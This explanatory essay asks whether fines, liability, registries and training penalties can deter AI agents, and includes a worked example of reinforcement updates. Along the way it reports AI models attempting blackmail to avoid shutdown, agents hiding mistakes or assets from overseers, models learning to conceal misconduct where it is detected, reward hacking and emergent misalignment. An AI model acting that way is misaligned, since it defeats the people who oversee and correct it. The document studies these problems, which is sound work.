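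In *Disambiguating the "Guilty Look"*, Alexandra Horowitz (2009) found that dogs looked guilty in response to scolding. She asked the owners of 14 dogs to forbid them a treat and leave the room. She controlled whether each dog ate the treat and what she told the owner, so some owners scolded dogs that had not eaten it. The dogs looked no guiltier when they had eaten the treat than when they had not. They looked guiltier when their owners scolded them, and this effect was strongest in dogs that had not eaten the treat. The look was therefore not evidence that the dogs knew they had done wrong, though many owners believe it is. It may still be useful, since an owner who sees it may stop scolding.

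### The mechanisms and what they require

In real life these mechanisms usually work together. An arrest threatens a person with prison and also with disgrace, and a restorative conference may work through guilt, through a better understanding of the harm or through the presence of the offender's family. The research nevertheless points to five ways in which blame or punishment can change behaviour, and each of them requires something different of its target:

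- Expected cost deters an agent that can foresee a sanction, connect it with its own act and lose something it wants to keep. The sanction must also reach whoever makes the decision, which is why a fine on a company can leave a manager unmoved.
- Social standing matters to an agent that wants others' approval or needs their cooperation. Others must be able to recognise it later and remember what it did.
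- Guilt requires an agent to see an act as its own and as wrong, and to want to put it right. If it responds to criticism by blaming others, the effect may reverse.
- Understanding a norm requires an agent to grasp what a sanction is for, and so to distinguish a penalty from a price and deserved punishment from spite. The people who punish must also be reasonably consistent about what they condemn.
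- Conditioning requires only that consequences change the agent's later behaviour. They have to follow the right act closely and reliably, because the agent has no idea of wrongdoing to tell it which act they were for.

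## Legal and economic proposals for sanctioning AI agents

In 2015, an art project gave a computer program 100 dollars in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace. The program, called Random Darknet Shopper, bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and a Swiss gallery exhibited both. The police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) asks whether a court could convict an AI program itself. There would be little need to do so if the people behind the program were easy to find and knew what it might do, so Abbott and Sarch imagine a purchase that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. A program that buys class materials for Harvard students learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material. It has the material shipped to student housing,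 and students die. The programmers had lawful aims and took reasonable care. Abbott and Sarch call this a *Hard AI Crime*, in which a machine does something that would be a crime for a person, but no identifiable person is criminally at fault. They expect such cases to be rare, because usually somebody has used the machine as a tool or ignored an obvious risk.

### Convicting a machine to deter its owners

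Most crimes require a guilty mind, such as an intention to cause harm or knowledge that harm will follow. Companies have no minds, so courts attribute an employee's state of mind to the company if the employee was doing his job and acting partly for the company's benefit. Abbott and Sarch suggest that courts could attribute the intentions of a developer, owner or user to an AI system in the same way. But this wouldn't work in the Harvard case, because nobody there had a guilty intention.

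Abbott and Sarch's second suggestion is *strict liability*, which allows a conviction without proof of a guilty mind. Many legal scholars think it unjust to convict blameless people. Abbott and Sarch reply that this injustice doesn't arise for AI systems because they have no consciousness or interests, though they accept that it would if a machine could suffer. Even a strict liability offence normally requires a voluntary act, and it is unclear whether a machine can perform one. A legislature could address this problem by giving AI systems a duty to avoid certain harms and making it an offence to breach that duty.

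The most speculative option is to define a machine's guilty states of mind by its behavior. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone who intends an outcome adjusts his conduct to make it more likely. If a self-driving car intended to hit a pedestrian, it would steer after him when he stepped aside, whereas a car that had failed to notice him would not. Abbott and Sarch think a court could look for such adjustments with the help of expert witnesses, though the inquiry might be very expensive.

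Peter Asaro, who writes on robot ethics, argues that punishment deters only agents that can recognise how their own choices resemble those of others who were punished. Abbott and Sarch largely concede this about machines. They think AI systems as people now run them will probably not respond to punishment, and they don't expect convicting one system to deter another. They hope instead to change the behaviour of developers, owners and users. If a court orders the destruction of a harmful system, these people lose the money it would have made them, which gives others a reason to build and run their systems more carefully.

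Destroying an AI system to deter people is general deterrence of humans, even though the machine is the defendant. It is also a clumsy threat, because the owner's loss depends on what the software was worth to him, which may have little to do with the harm. If he can rebuild the shopping program for a few hundred dollars, its destruction hardly matters to him, even though students have died. A court could fine the owner as much as the case required. The definition of a Hard AI Crime raises another problem, because if everyone took reasonable care, the threat can only push people to take more than reasonable care or to stop using such systems.

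Abbott and Sarch also list some benefits of punishing AI that don't depend on deterrence. A conviction shows victims that the state takes their injuries seriously. People readily see humanlike robots as blameworthy, so they may lose respect for a legal system that never condemns one. But Abbott and Sarch also warn that satisfying a public wish for revenge could resemble mob justice.

Abbott and Sarch conclude that there is a coherent case for punishing AI, but that punishment isn't justified because other measures would provide much the same benefits with less disruption. A court can convict only a legal person, so legislators would have to give AI systems some form of legal personality. That status could at first carry duties and no rights, but Abbott and Sarch fear "rights creep", in which a new kind of legal person gradually gains rights. They point to American companies, which have won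 wider rights to political speech and religious exemptions. They also worry that criminal trials would encourage people to treat machines as more human than they are.

Abbott and Sarch would prefer to designate a *Responsible Person* for each AI system. This would be the manufacturer or supplier for a commercial product, and the owner for any other system. If there is no owner, it would be the developer, or the user if nobody can identify the developer. The Responsible Person would have legal duties to supervise the system, and negligently or recklessly failing in them would be a crime. For harms that are nobody's fault, Abbott and Sarch suggest a compensation fund paid for by a tax on AI owners, developers or users, like the American scheme for people injured by vaccines. The fund would help the families of the Harvard students, but it would do little to prevent another accident if careful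 and careless owners paid the same tax.

### Agents that do not care about money

Since Abbott and Sarch wrote, companies have started selling AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A user might give one $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million from online retail. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) asks whether the usual ways of controlling human agents would work on such a system. Economists call the person who delegates a task the *principal*, and they expect the principal to control an agent through rewards and penalties, which rely on the agent's self-interest.

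Kolt objects that AI agents do not, by default, explicitly value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or confinement could deter them. They also may not mind a bad reputation. He cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize".

Developers could try to give AI agents the self-interest they lack, but Kolt thinks this might backfire. Suppose a company gives its purchasing agent a bank account, trains it to protect the balance, and fines it 300 dollars for each mistake it reports. If the agent makes a mistake that will cost the company 5,000 dollars unless someone corrects it quickly, it has a reason to hide the mistake. Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's point that programming machines to care about their own resources would create the conflicts of interest that agency law is meant to solve. Similarly,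 an agent that values its freedom has a reason to resist being shut down, and shutting an agent down is one of the main ways to stop it from doing harm.

He adds that AI agents often fail because they lack the competence for a task. A customer service agent may misstate a company's refund policy because a question is unlike anything in its training. Penalties can't correct such failures, just as the threat of punishment does little to stop a pilot from misreading the altimeter.

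*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) is more hopeful about deterrence. It argues that an agent need not value money for its own sake, because it needs resources for whatever else it is trying to do, including computing power just to run. If a sanction sets back an agent's goal by more than a harmful act advances it, a competent agent will refrain from the act. The paper describes this argument as purely pragmatic and independent of whether AI systems are conscious.

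The disagreement is partly about which kind of agent is being sanctioned. An agent that runs on a company's servers for ten minutes to book a flight owns nothing and has no later plans, so Kolt is right that it would need some artificial self-interest before a fine could deter it. The argument of Arbel and colleagues fits an agent that runs an online shop for two years and pays its own bills, because it could no longer buy stock if a court emptied its account.

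But Kolt's warning also applies to the second agent. If it needs money to reach its goal, it has a reason to obey the law when it expects to be caught, but also a reason to hide its assets from a court. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. They take this as evidence that AI systems already pursue goals that people did not choose for them, so they think the law must give these systems incentives of their own. But letting agents own property also gives them more to protect.

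### Arrested ships

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society grants to solve practical problems. This approach is meant to avoid the question of what AI systems really are. Because the parts of the bundle can be granted separately, a society could make an AI system liable to sanctions without allowing it to vote.

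Leibo and colleagues' main example is an AI system that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, the system keeps running, and years later it harms someone. They compare it to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Under maritime law, a claimant can sue the ship itself, and a court can have it arrested. If the owners don't come to court and settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the judgment. They suggest that a court could likewise seize an AI system's operating capital or "arrest" its software.

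Sanctioning an AI system requires it to be *addressable*, meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear consequences. A company is addressable through its official registration and headquarters. An AI system could register with a trusted authority or have a cryptographic address, a digital identifier that it can prove is its own.

The comparison with ships is more useful for compensation than for deterrence. Arresting a ship works because its owner wants it back and other owners hear about the arrest. The AI system in the example has no living owner to respond in this way. Seizing its capital could still compensate the victim and incapacitate the system by stopping it from operating. The threat of seizure would deter the system only if the system foresaw it and changed its plans, as the shopkeeping agent might.

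### Corporations run by AI

Even an agent that can foresee a sanction may be hard to identify. Arbel and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a man asks his AI assistant to speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can work out which one authorised the connection.

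Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI systems. *Thin identity* connects an AI system's actions to a human being, so that the law can hold the right person responsible. *Thick identity* distinguishes one AI agent from another by finding a lasting unit with its own coherent goals. Deterring agents directly requires thick identity, because a sanction that falls on the wrong agent gives the wrongdoer no reason to change.

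They propose to establish both through an *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp could own property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name. Humans would own it and AI agents would run it. Its owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could then grant limited powers to other agents. The law would recognise a contract or payment as the A-corp's own only if it carried the certificate. Since the law would require identifiable human owners, every such contract or payment would be traceable to a person.

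Thick identity is supposed to develop more gradually. The A-corp holds the money and compute its manager needs, and another agent with access could spend them on its own projects. The manager therefore has reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and to check on them regularly. A-corps that choose badly waste their resources and eventually fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with stable goals. Paying damages would leave such an A-corp with fewer resources for those goals, so the agents in charge take precautions even if none of them cares about the law.

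The same process could favour lawbreaking if enforcement is weak. Competition removes A-corps that lose resources, so it removes those that refuse to commit a wrong when that wrong is profitable on average. Adding AI managers to a company doesn't make its wrongs more likely to be detected. The research on companies also found that a fine may not affect the manager who made the decision, and the same could happen inside an A-corp. A subordinate agent with its own goals loses nothing when the corporation pays damages, unless the manager cuts its access to compute or takes away its powers.

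### When a new identity costs 5

Cheap re-registration is a more basic problem for any fine on an AI agent. Suppose a trading agent with only 500 dollars cheats a customer, and a court fines it 10,000 dollars. Before the court can freeze its account, the agent moves its money to a new registration and keeps trading, losing only the 5-dollar registration fee.

Under the economists' condition, this would deter little. If the chance of detection *q* is 0.2 and an agent loses its gain when caught, a wrong is profitable on average when the gain exceeds a quarter of the sanction. The sanction here is what the agent actually loses, regardless of the figure the court announces. If that loss is 5 dollars, any wrong worth more than 1.25 dollars is profitable. If the agent had to pay the full 10,000-dollar fine, only a wrong worth more than 2,500 dollars would be.

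| What happens after the agent is caught | What it loses | A wrong pays if it gains more than |
|---|---|---|
| It moves its money and registers again | 5 | 1.25 |
| The court freezes its account in time | 500 | 125 |
| The court also takes a deposit of 7,500 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| The agent pays the full fine | 10,000 | 2,500 |

(All amounts are in dollars.)

In the first three rows, the agent would lose 5 dollars even if the court fined it a million, so the rules on assets and identity have to change instead of the size of the fine.

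Faster freezing orders would help, but a court can take only what the agent has. A legislature could therefore require every agent to deposit money with a third party, an arrangement called *escrow*, before it starts trading. Abbott and Sarch mention capital requirements as a way to make punishing AI a stronger deterrent. In this example, a deposit of 7,500 dollars would deter cheating worth up to 2,000 dollars. It would also keep out many honest agents whose business is too small to justify tying up so much money.

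The deposit must apply to every registration. Otherwise the agent could divide its 500 dollars among 20 registrations, and a court that froze one account would take only 25 dollars. The agent must also expect to bear the loss itself. If a human owner always replaces the deposit, the fine may deter the owner, but the agent has as much money as before.

Compulsory insurance could compensate the victim without requiring a large deposit. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or if somebody else has taken on their liability, which an insurer could do. If the insurer pays the customer and then raises the agent's premium by 600 dollars a year for five years, the agent loses 3,000 dollars, and cheating is profitable only when it brings in more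 than 750 dollars. But a new registration for 5 dollars would also restore the old premium. To prevent this, insurers would have to recognise the returning agent or charge all newcomers as much as known cheats.

A registry of AI agents needs a rule for deciding when a new registration belongs to an old agent. The rule could consider whether the new agent has the old one's memory, customers or money, or whether the same person controls it. This would be better evidence than matching model weights, which can't settle the question because thousands of unrelated agents may run on the same model, and one agent can switch models halfway through a task. Once it identifies a successor, the registry could transfer the old agent's unpaid fines to it and refuse to register anyone who still owes one. The human owner is easier to recognise than the software, so checking owners' identities alone would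 catch many evasions.

Registration must also be hard to avoid, because an agent won't pay a deposit if banks, marketplaces and cloud providers will deal with it anyway. Abbott and Sarch point out that even simple software could cause serious harm in unforeseen ways, so a government might have to register almost every AI system. They doubt that the benefits would justify the cost.

Deletion is also a weaker threat when an agent can be replaced. If an agent cares about finishing a task and another copy can finish it just as well, deleting one copy barely sets back the agent's goal. An A-corp is harder to replace because its copies depend on the same money and compute. Losing those resources would set back their shared goal however many copies remained. This threat would work only if the owner could not start a new A-corp with the same managers and clean accounts.

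People already do something similar with companies, by putting a risky business into a company with very little capital and letting it go bankrupt when the claims arrive. Abbott and Sarch note that courts can sometimes hold the people behind such a company liable. AI agents make this faster and cheaper, and there may be nobody behind the agent for a court to pursue.

### Rules that apply before the act

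In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a register as part of their Autonomy Under Law Architecture. They argue that existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the authority to let it act. Courts answer such questions long after the event, while agents may act across several organisations within seconds.

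Under their proposal, each AI system would be a registered legal object tied to at least one identified person or organisation. It would carry digital legal instruments, which are rules that software can check when the agent acts. These rules could take account of the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. The system would also have a "legal kill switch" for revoking the agent's authority.

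In the trading example, the software might block the dishonest sale before the customer lost anything. This would work even on an agent indifferent to fines and disapproval, because it is a form of incapacitation and does not rely on the agent's motives. The agent might still cheat wherever the checks did not apply. The records could deter people, since a company that deploys a reckless agent is easier to catch if the register links the company to everything the agent does.

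Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents, which would remove much of the advantage of running an unregistered one. They list participants outside the framework as one of its limits and empirical testing as an open question. It is therefore too early to say how well software could apply legal standards such as "reasonable care", which are much harder to turn into rules than a spending limit.

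### Liability for developers and deployers

Current law mostly assigns responsibility to the people and companies behind an AI agent rather than to the agent itself. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That year, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed on the basis that Workday, which supplied AI software for screening job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers that used the software.

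California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, applies a similar principle to civil claims. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case, and the defendant may still argue that something else caused the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. In the Harvard example, the university couldn't defend itself by blaming the shopping program, but it might still win by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

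Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personality to AI, as well as to things such as animals and bodies of water. These laws are an obstacle to convicting an AI system as a person in its own right. Their effect on an A-corp is less clear, because the legal person would be the corporation, not the AI agents that run it. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider "electronic personality" for robots. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea.

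The strongest economic argument for holding people liable is that they can often prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else. Suppose an agent has a 3% chance each year of causing 100,000 dollars of damage, and a monitoring system costing 1,000 dollars would cut the chance to 1%. A deployer who must pay for the damage saves an expected 2,000 dollars by monitoring, so he buys the system. If only the agent is liable and it has 500 dollars of the deployer's money, monitoring saves him an expected 10 dollars, so he doesn't buy it. A law that sanctioned the agent instead of its deployer could therefore make accidents more likely. This is a practical version of Wasserziehr's worry that blaming AI lets its makers avoid responsibility.

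Holding people liable for what AI agents do can also create bad incentives. Kolt points out that under ordinary agency law, a principal's liability depends on how much control the principal has over the agent. If courts applied this rule to AI, deployers could reduce their liability by supervising their agents less. He suggests allocating liability based on who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it. This would often place liability on the developer, who can test and alter the system, although a deployer who gives an agent access to a company's bank account also has considerable control.

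He also finds a problem with the rule that agents with special skills must meet a higher standard of care. Expecting more from a medical AI agent than from a general assistant seems sensible, but it might lead large developers to avoid building specialised agents and leave them to companies with less money to spend on safety.

Fault-based liability is hardest to apply when an agent behaves unpredictably. Kolt doubts that it makes sense to limit liability to foreseeable harm when AI agents are so unpredictable. Blycha and colleagues think existing law already partly solves this, because a defendant need only foresee the general kind of harm, not exactly how it will come about. After several published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions, a company could hardly claim that it never expected this. On this reasoning, some cases that Abbott and Sarch would have called unforeseeable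 in 2019 would now be foreseeable.

A court may soon have to consider how much care a developer owes the public. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models, including the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and made misleading public statements about safety. If the state wins, the judgment will be against a company with large assets and a name it can't cheaply replace, so the threat of similar suits should deter other developers more than a fine on any of the agents would.

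Strict liability would go further and make the developer or deployer pay even when nobody was careless. It would compensate the Harvard families and give companies a reason to look for dangers that a reasonable person might miss. Abbott and Sarch find it less troubling in civil law than in criminal law, where it means condemning people who did nothing wrong. Blycha and colleagues consider strict liability an open question and warn that companies may stop using agents if they can't measure or insure the risk.

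Neither kind of liability works well when there is nobody to sue, such as when a system outlives its owner or when anonymous volunteers build and release an agent. Arbel and colleagues also expect more cases in which an agent's owner could not reasonably have prevented what it did. Direct sanctions would be most useful in these cases, provided that the agent has something to lose and can't easily replace its identity.

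If a developer can be sued, liability may also affect the agent indirectly. Lemley and Casey, whom Kolt quotes, argue that a legal penalty can deter a robot only if its programming accounts for the cost. A developer who expects to pay $10,000 for each fraud has a reason to penalise fraud in training. Depending on what it learned from those training penalties, the agent may then avoid fraud even if it has no bank account and knows nothing about the law.

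## What penalties in training change in a model

When a developer penalises fraud or dangerous driving in training, the penalty is only a number that the training program uses to adjust the model's weights. A model with one weight is enough to show how the adjustment works and what it has in common with deterrence.

### One penalty, step by step

Suppose that a self-driving car can either wait at a crossing or take a shortcut by cutting across in front of pedestrians. It takes the shortcut with probability

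*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*θ*)),

where *θ* is its only adjustable number. This formula, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. At *θ* = 0 the car takes the shortcut half the time, and a lower *θ* makes the shortcut less likely. One round of reinforcement learning then runs as follows:

1. The car chooses at random, with *p* = 0.5, and happens to take the shortcut.
2. The reward function scores the shortcut at −1.
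3. The training program calculates how steeply the logarithm of *p* rises with *θ*. For the logistic function this slope is 1 − *p*, or 0.5.
4. The program multiplies the slope by the score and by the *learning rate*, a number that sets the size of each step. With a learning rate of 1, the result is 0.5 × −1 × 1 = −0.5.
5. The program adds this result to *θ*, which moves from 0 to −0.5. The car will now take the shortcut with probability 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)), or about 0.38.

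A second penalised shortcut would lower *p* to about 0.25. If the car waits, it scores 0 and nothing changes, so it can learn from the penalty only by taking the shortcut. The developer could instead give one point for waiting and none for the shortcut. If the car waits on its first trip, the same calculation also moves *θ* by −0.5. With only two options, rewarding one has the same effect as penalising the other.

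For a language model, the training program calculates a slope for every weight and adjusts them all in the same way.

Now suppose that the shortcut earns *g* points when nobody detects it and costs *F* points when somebody does, which happens with probability *q*. Waiting still scores 0. At a learning rate of 1, the average change in *θ* per trip is

*p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *q*)*g* − *qF*].

The *p* is there because only trips with a shortcut change anything, and 1 − *p* is the slope from step 3. Both are positive, so the direction depends on the expression in square brackets. This is the same expression that must exceed zero for a wrong to pay, so training discourages the shortcut on average only when the shortcut doesn't pay. If *g* is 1 and *q* is 0.2, the first round has these effects:

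| Sanction *F* | *p* after a detected shortcut | Average change in *θ* per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.05 | −0.10 |

Individual trips can differ greatly from the average. Four shortcuts in five go undetected, and an undetected shortcut on the first trip raises *p* to 0.62 whatever the sanction. So even with a sanction of 6, the car may become more likely to take the shortcut for several trips before its first penalty. After a heavy penalty it rarely takes the shortcut, so it learns little more about it. Developers reduce the role of luck by averaging over many attempts before they change the weights.

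### Deterrence, conditioning or reform

The same inequality describes a calculating offender and a car that has no information about sanctions. The offender estimates *q* and *F* and acts on the estimate. For the car, *q* and *F* are part of the training set-up, and training leaves only a lower *θ* in the car. Training of this kind is therefore not specific deterrence, because the car would drive the same way if the city announced that it had abolished traffic fines, whereas the offender would start taking shortcuts again.

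Conditioning is a better description. Like a puppy swatted for approaching the meat, the car becomes less likely to repeat what it was penalized for. The puppies' aversion wore off after a couple of weeks, whereas the car's will last as long as the developer keeps the weights frozen. If training continues without penalties, however, every shortcut earns *g* and raises *θ* again.

If the change lasts, it also counts as reform. It is harder to say whether the car has learned to care about pedestrians. If every crossing in its training had white stripes, a car that avoids driving fast over white stripes would have earned the same scores as one that gives way to people on foot. A developer could tell the two apart by testing them in a car park full of shoppers.

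A larger model can also learn something closer to deterrence. If the developer penalises shortcuts only on streets with cameras, and the model can detect the cameras, training will make shortcuts rarer on those streets and more common elsewhere, much as a driver learns to slow down near speed cameras. Penalising the visible signs of misconduct can also teach a model to conceal it. OpenAI remarks that a stock trader who covers his tracks well looks as lawful to an outsider as one who obeys the law.

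### Teaching machines by praise and criticism

The scores can also come from a person. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), a person trains a learning program by scoring its actions. The program builds a model of the person's scores and chooses the action it predicts will score highest. In Tetris, it cleared an average of more than 50 lines by its third game, learning about ten times faster than the best programs that taught themselves. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gives autonomous driving as an example of a field where learning by trial and error can do real harm.

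TAMER assumes that a person will always give the same action the same score, but people judge an action partly by what they have come to expect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking through certain squares. The participants scored every step on a scale from −50 to 50, labelled from an electric shock to treats. In the last round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. Participants whose dog had previously walked straight through the forbidden squares gave its first step in that round an average of +9.8. The average was −18.3 if the dog had always taken the roundabout route, and −10.8 if it had previously taken the best one.

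Reinforcement learning has a similar measure, the *advantage* of an action, which is the action's value minus the average value of what the learner currently does in that situation. Suppose that racing over a crossing is worth −10, crawling over it −2, and stopping 0. Crawling then has an advantage of about 8 for a car that nearly always races, and deserves praise, but an advantage of about −2 for a car that nearly always stops, and deserves criticism.

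MacGlashan and colleagues built their learning method, COACH, on this idea. COACH treats a person's feedback as an estimate of the advantage and adjusts the learner directly, using the same kind of calculation as in the crossing example. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each.

TAMER learned only the simpler behaviours on the same robot and tended to forget them. In one demonstration, the trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it a single reward for this, and it started moving forward. The single reward had lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still below its estimate for moving forward, so mild praise acted as a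 penalty. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes staying still more likely. The comparison is informal, since the trainer had helped to design COACH.

People who reward and punish a learner might mean this as an incentive for it to maximise rewards, or as a sign of what they want it to do. To tell these apart, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, had participants teach virtual dogs to walk along a garden path to a house without stepping on the flower beds. If a person rewards every step in the right direction, a dog that reads the rewards as signs will work out that it should go to the house, while a dog that tries to maximise rewards can earn more by walking back and forth.

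Suppose a dog is four steps from the house and earns a biscuit for each step forward but nothing for a step back. If it walks straight home, it earns four biscuits. If it has ten steps, it can take three back and seven forward, earning seven biscuits and still getting home. With unlimited time, it would have no reason to go in. Its owner could solve the problem by rewarding only the final step, or by giving a penalty for each step back that outweighs the value of a biscuit.

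In the first experiment, 39 people scored 24 steps, each by a different dog. The scores from 36 of these people contained at least one loop that a dog could have followed for a net reward. In a second experiment, the dog improved from day to day. People gave smaller rewards as it got better, but they still rewarded the steps along the path after it had performed perfectly for seven days.

Ho and colleagues then had 180 people train on-screen dogs controlled by real learning programs. Some programs maximised reward, and others used the feedback as evidence of what the teacher wanted. After ten rounds, dogs of both kinds generally kept to the path, but only those that used the feedback as evidence went into the house consistently. The reward-maximisers kept collecting praise on the path, and their teachers did not cut the rewards. A simulated teacher with a more suitable scoring scheme could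 train every kind of dog. The pattern was similar when the learners appeared as children.

These experiments cast doubt on the simple plan of turning people's complaints into negative scores for a machine to learn from. A pedestrian who shouts at a car means that the car did something wrong. A reward-maximiser would treat the shout as lost points that it could make up by earning praise at the next crossing. The parents who were fined for collecting their children late may have made a similar mistake by treating the fine as a price. Developers face the same problem when they train chatbots on users' ratings, as happened with an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

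People usually try to work out what a punishment is meant to communicate. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect harmless punishments to work as well as harmful ones if they communicate as much. A machine that could interpret punishment this way might learn from a mild rebuke, without anyone having to work out how large a penalty to impose. It would also need a reason to do what the critic wants. Ho and colleagues built that reason into their interpreting dogs from the start.

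### Learning from wrong answers alone

When there are more than two options, a penalty makes one less likely but doesn't specify which of the others is better. Suppose the car cuts across with probability 0.5, waits with probability 0.4 and swerves onto the pavement with probability 0.1. After one penalty of −1 for cutting across, the same kind of update changes the probabilities to about 0.30, 0.59 and 0.11. Nearly all the lost probability goes to waiting, because waiting was already likelier than swerving. If swerving had started at 0.4 and waiting at 0.1, the same penalty would have raised swerving to about 0.59.

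Penalties alone can teach a language model a good deal. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on 7,500 mathematics problems. A program scored each answer +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. Some runs used only the wrong answers, some used only the right ones, and others used standard methods that learn from both. Psychologists would call training on only the wrong answers punishment, since they use "negative reinforcement" for the removal of something unpleasant.

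One of the models, Qwen3-4B, solved 94.0% of the test problems in the main benchmark at the first attempt after training only on its wrong answers. A standard method that used both right and wrong answers reached 93.9%. With 64 attempts at each problem, the figures were 98.0% and 98.2%. Training only on right answers did not improve this model. It improved the other model's first attempts but made its answers less varied. With more than eight attempts at each problem, that model solved fewer problems than it had before training.

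According to Zhu and colleagues, penalising a wrong answer makes it less likely and spreads the lost probability over the alternatives, mostly those that were already likely. Rewarding a right answer takes probability from all other answers, including other correct ones. They conclude that penalties refine a model's existing knowledge and do not introduce entirely new behaviour.

The results for Qwen3-4B illustrate the limitation. The model has a mode in which it reasons at length before answering, and in that mode it could already solve 94.5% of the problems on the first attempt. The penalties helped it do nearly as well with the mode off. A model with no good alternative to fall back on would have less to gain. This is one reason to doubt that punishment could give a machine moral understanding it lacked, although it might bring out understanding the machine already had.

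The choice of wrong answers matters too. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that during a critical phase of training, each additional negative example can improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional positive one. Near misses are particularly useful, because criticism of a convincing mistake shows a learner more about where right and wrong divide than criticism of obvious nonsense does. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, which then serve as training material.

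Mathematics is an unusually easy subject for this kind of training, because a program can check every answer. But the scoring in Zhu and colleagues' method is still crude. It gives every piece of text in an answer the same score, so a correct first line loses a point along with the error that follows it. In a fraud case, a developer may not know whether there was any wrongdoing, let alone which step was to blame.

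### When trained misconduct spreads

Training a model on one kind of conduct can also change how it behaves in other situations. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* when an otherwise well-behaved model is trained on material that is unsafe in one narrow way and becomes broadly misaligned, meaning that it acts against the aims its developers intended it to have. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) credits the finding to a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues and cites later work showing that it can occur in realistic training.

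Extending the crossing example shows how this could happen. Suppose the car's chance of running a red light depends on the same *θ* as its chance of cutting across, except that the formula first subtracts 2 from *θ*. At *θ* = 0, the car runs 12% of red lights. A developer then trains it on a recorded example of the shortcut, which has the same effect as a score of +1 for taking it. *θ* rises to 0.5, and the car's chance of running a red light rises to 18%, though no red light appeared in training. A penalty for the shortcut would have lowered that chance to 8%. In this simple car, good and bad lessons carry over equally well, but in real models one kind may carry over more than the other.

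If the reward function misses a fraud and gives the model full marks, it encourages that fraud and may encourage other kinds of misconduct. A reward function that catches mostly obvious frauds can therefore do harm by rewarding subtle ones.

In *inoculation prompting*, developers try to counter bad behaviour by adding an instruction to the training text that permits or asks for it. They leave the instruction out when they put the model to use. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a study by Tan and colleagues in which this prevented emergent misalignment, and one by Azarbal and colleagues in which it reduced *reward hacking*, where a model exploits flaws in the scoring to earn points without doing the task properly.

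The crossing example suggests one reason why permission might help. Suppose that a note saying "this is a closed test track" adds 2 to *θ* whenever it is in the context, so that the car takes the shortcut 88% of the time. The slope in step 3 is one minus this probability, so training on a recorded example of the shortcut with the note in the context raises *θ* by only 0.12. Afterwards, the car takes the shortcut 53% of the time without the note, compared with 62% if the developer had trained it on the same example with no note. The example hardly changes what the car does elsewhere because the note had already made the shortcut likely.

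A prohibition has the opposite effect in this model. If the note reads "never cut across" and subtracts 2, the car takes the shortcut only 12% of the time, and an example of it doing so raises *θ* by 0.88. The car then takes the shortcut 71% of the time when there is no note. If real models learn in a similar way, the worst training material is misconduct that the developer rewards even though the instructions forbid it. A developer could accidentally produce a lot of this material by writing a strict rule and enforcing it badly.

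Permission has limits as a remedy. Anthropic found that instructions that bring out the bad behaviour more strongly tend to inoculate better, but the relationship is noisy, so it may be hard to choose a good instruction in advance. In some cases, repeating the training material more often weakened the protection. The same happens with the car. After seven examples with the test-track note in place, *θ* has still risen slightly above the 0.5 that a single example would have produced without the note. Training also strengthens the effect of the note itself, so the car becomes more likely to cut across whenever someone tells it that it is on a test track, whether or not that is true.

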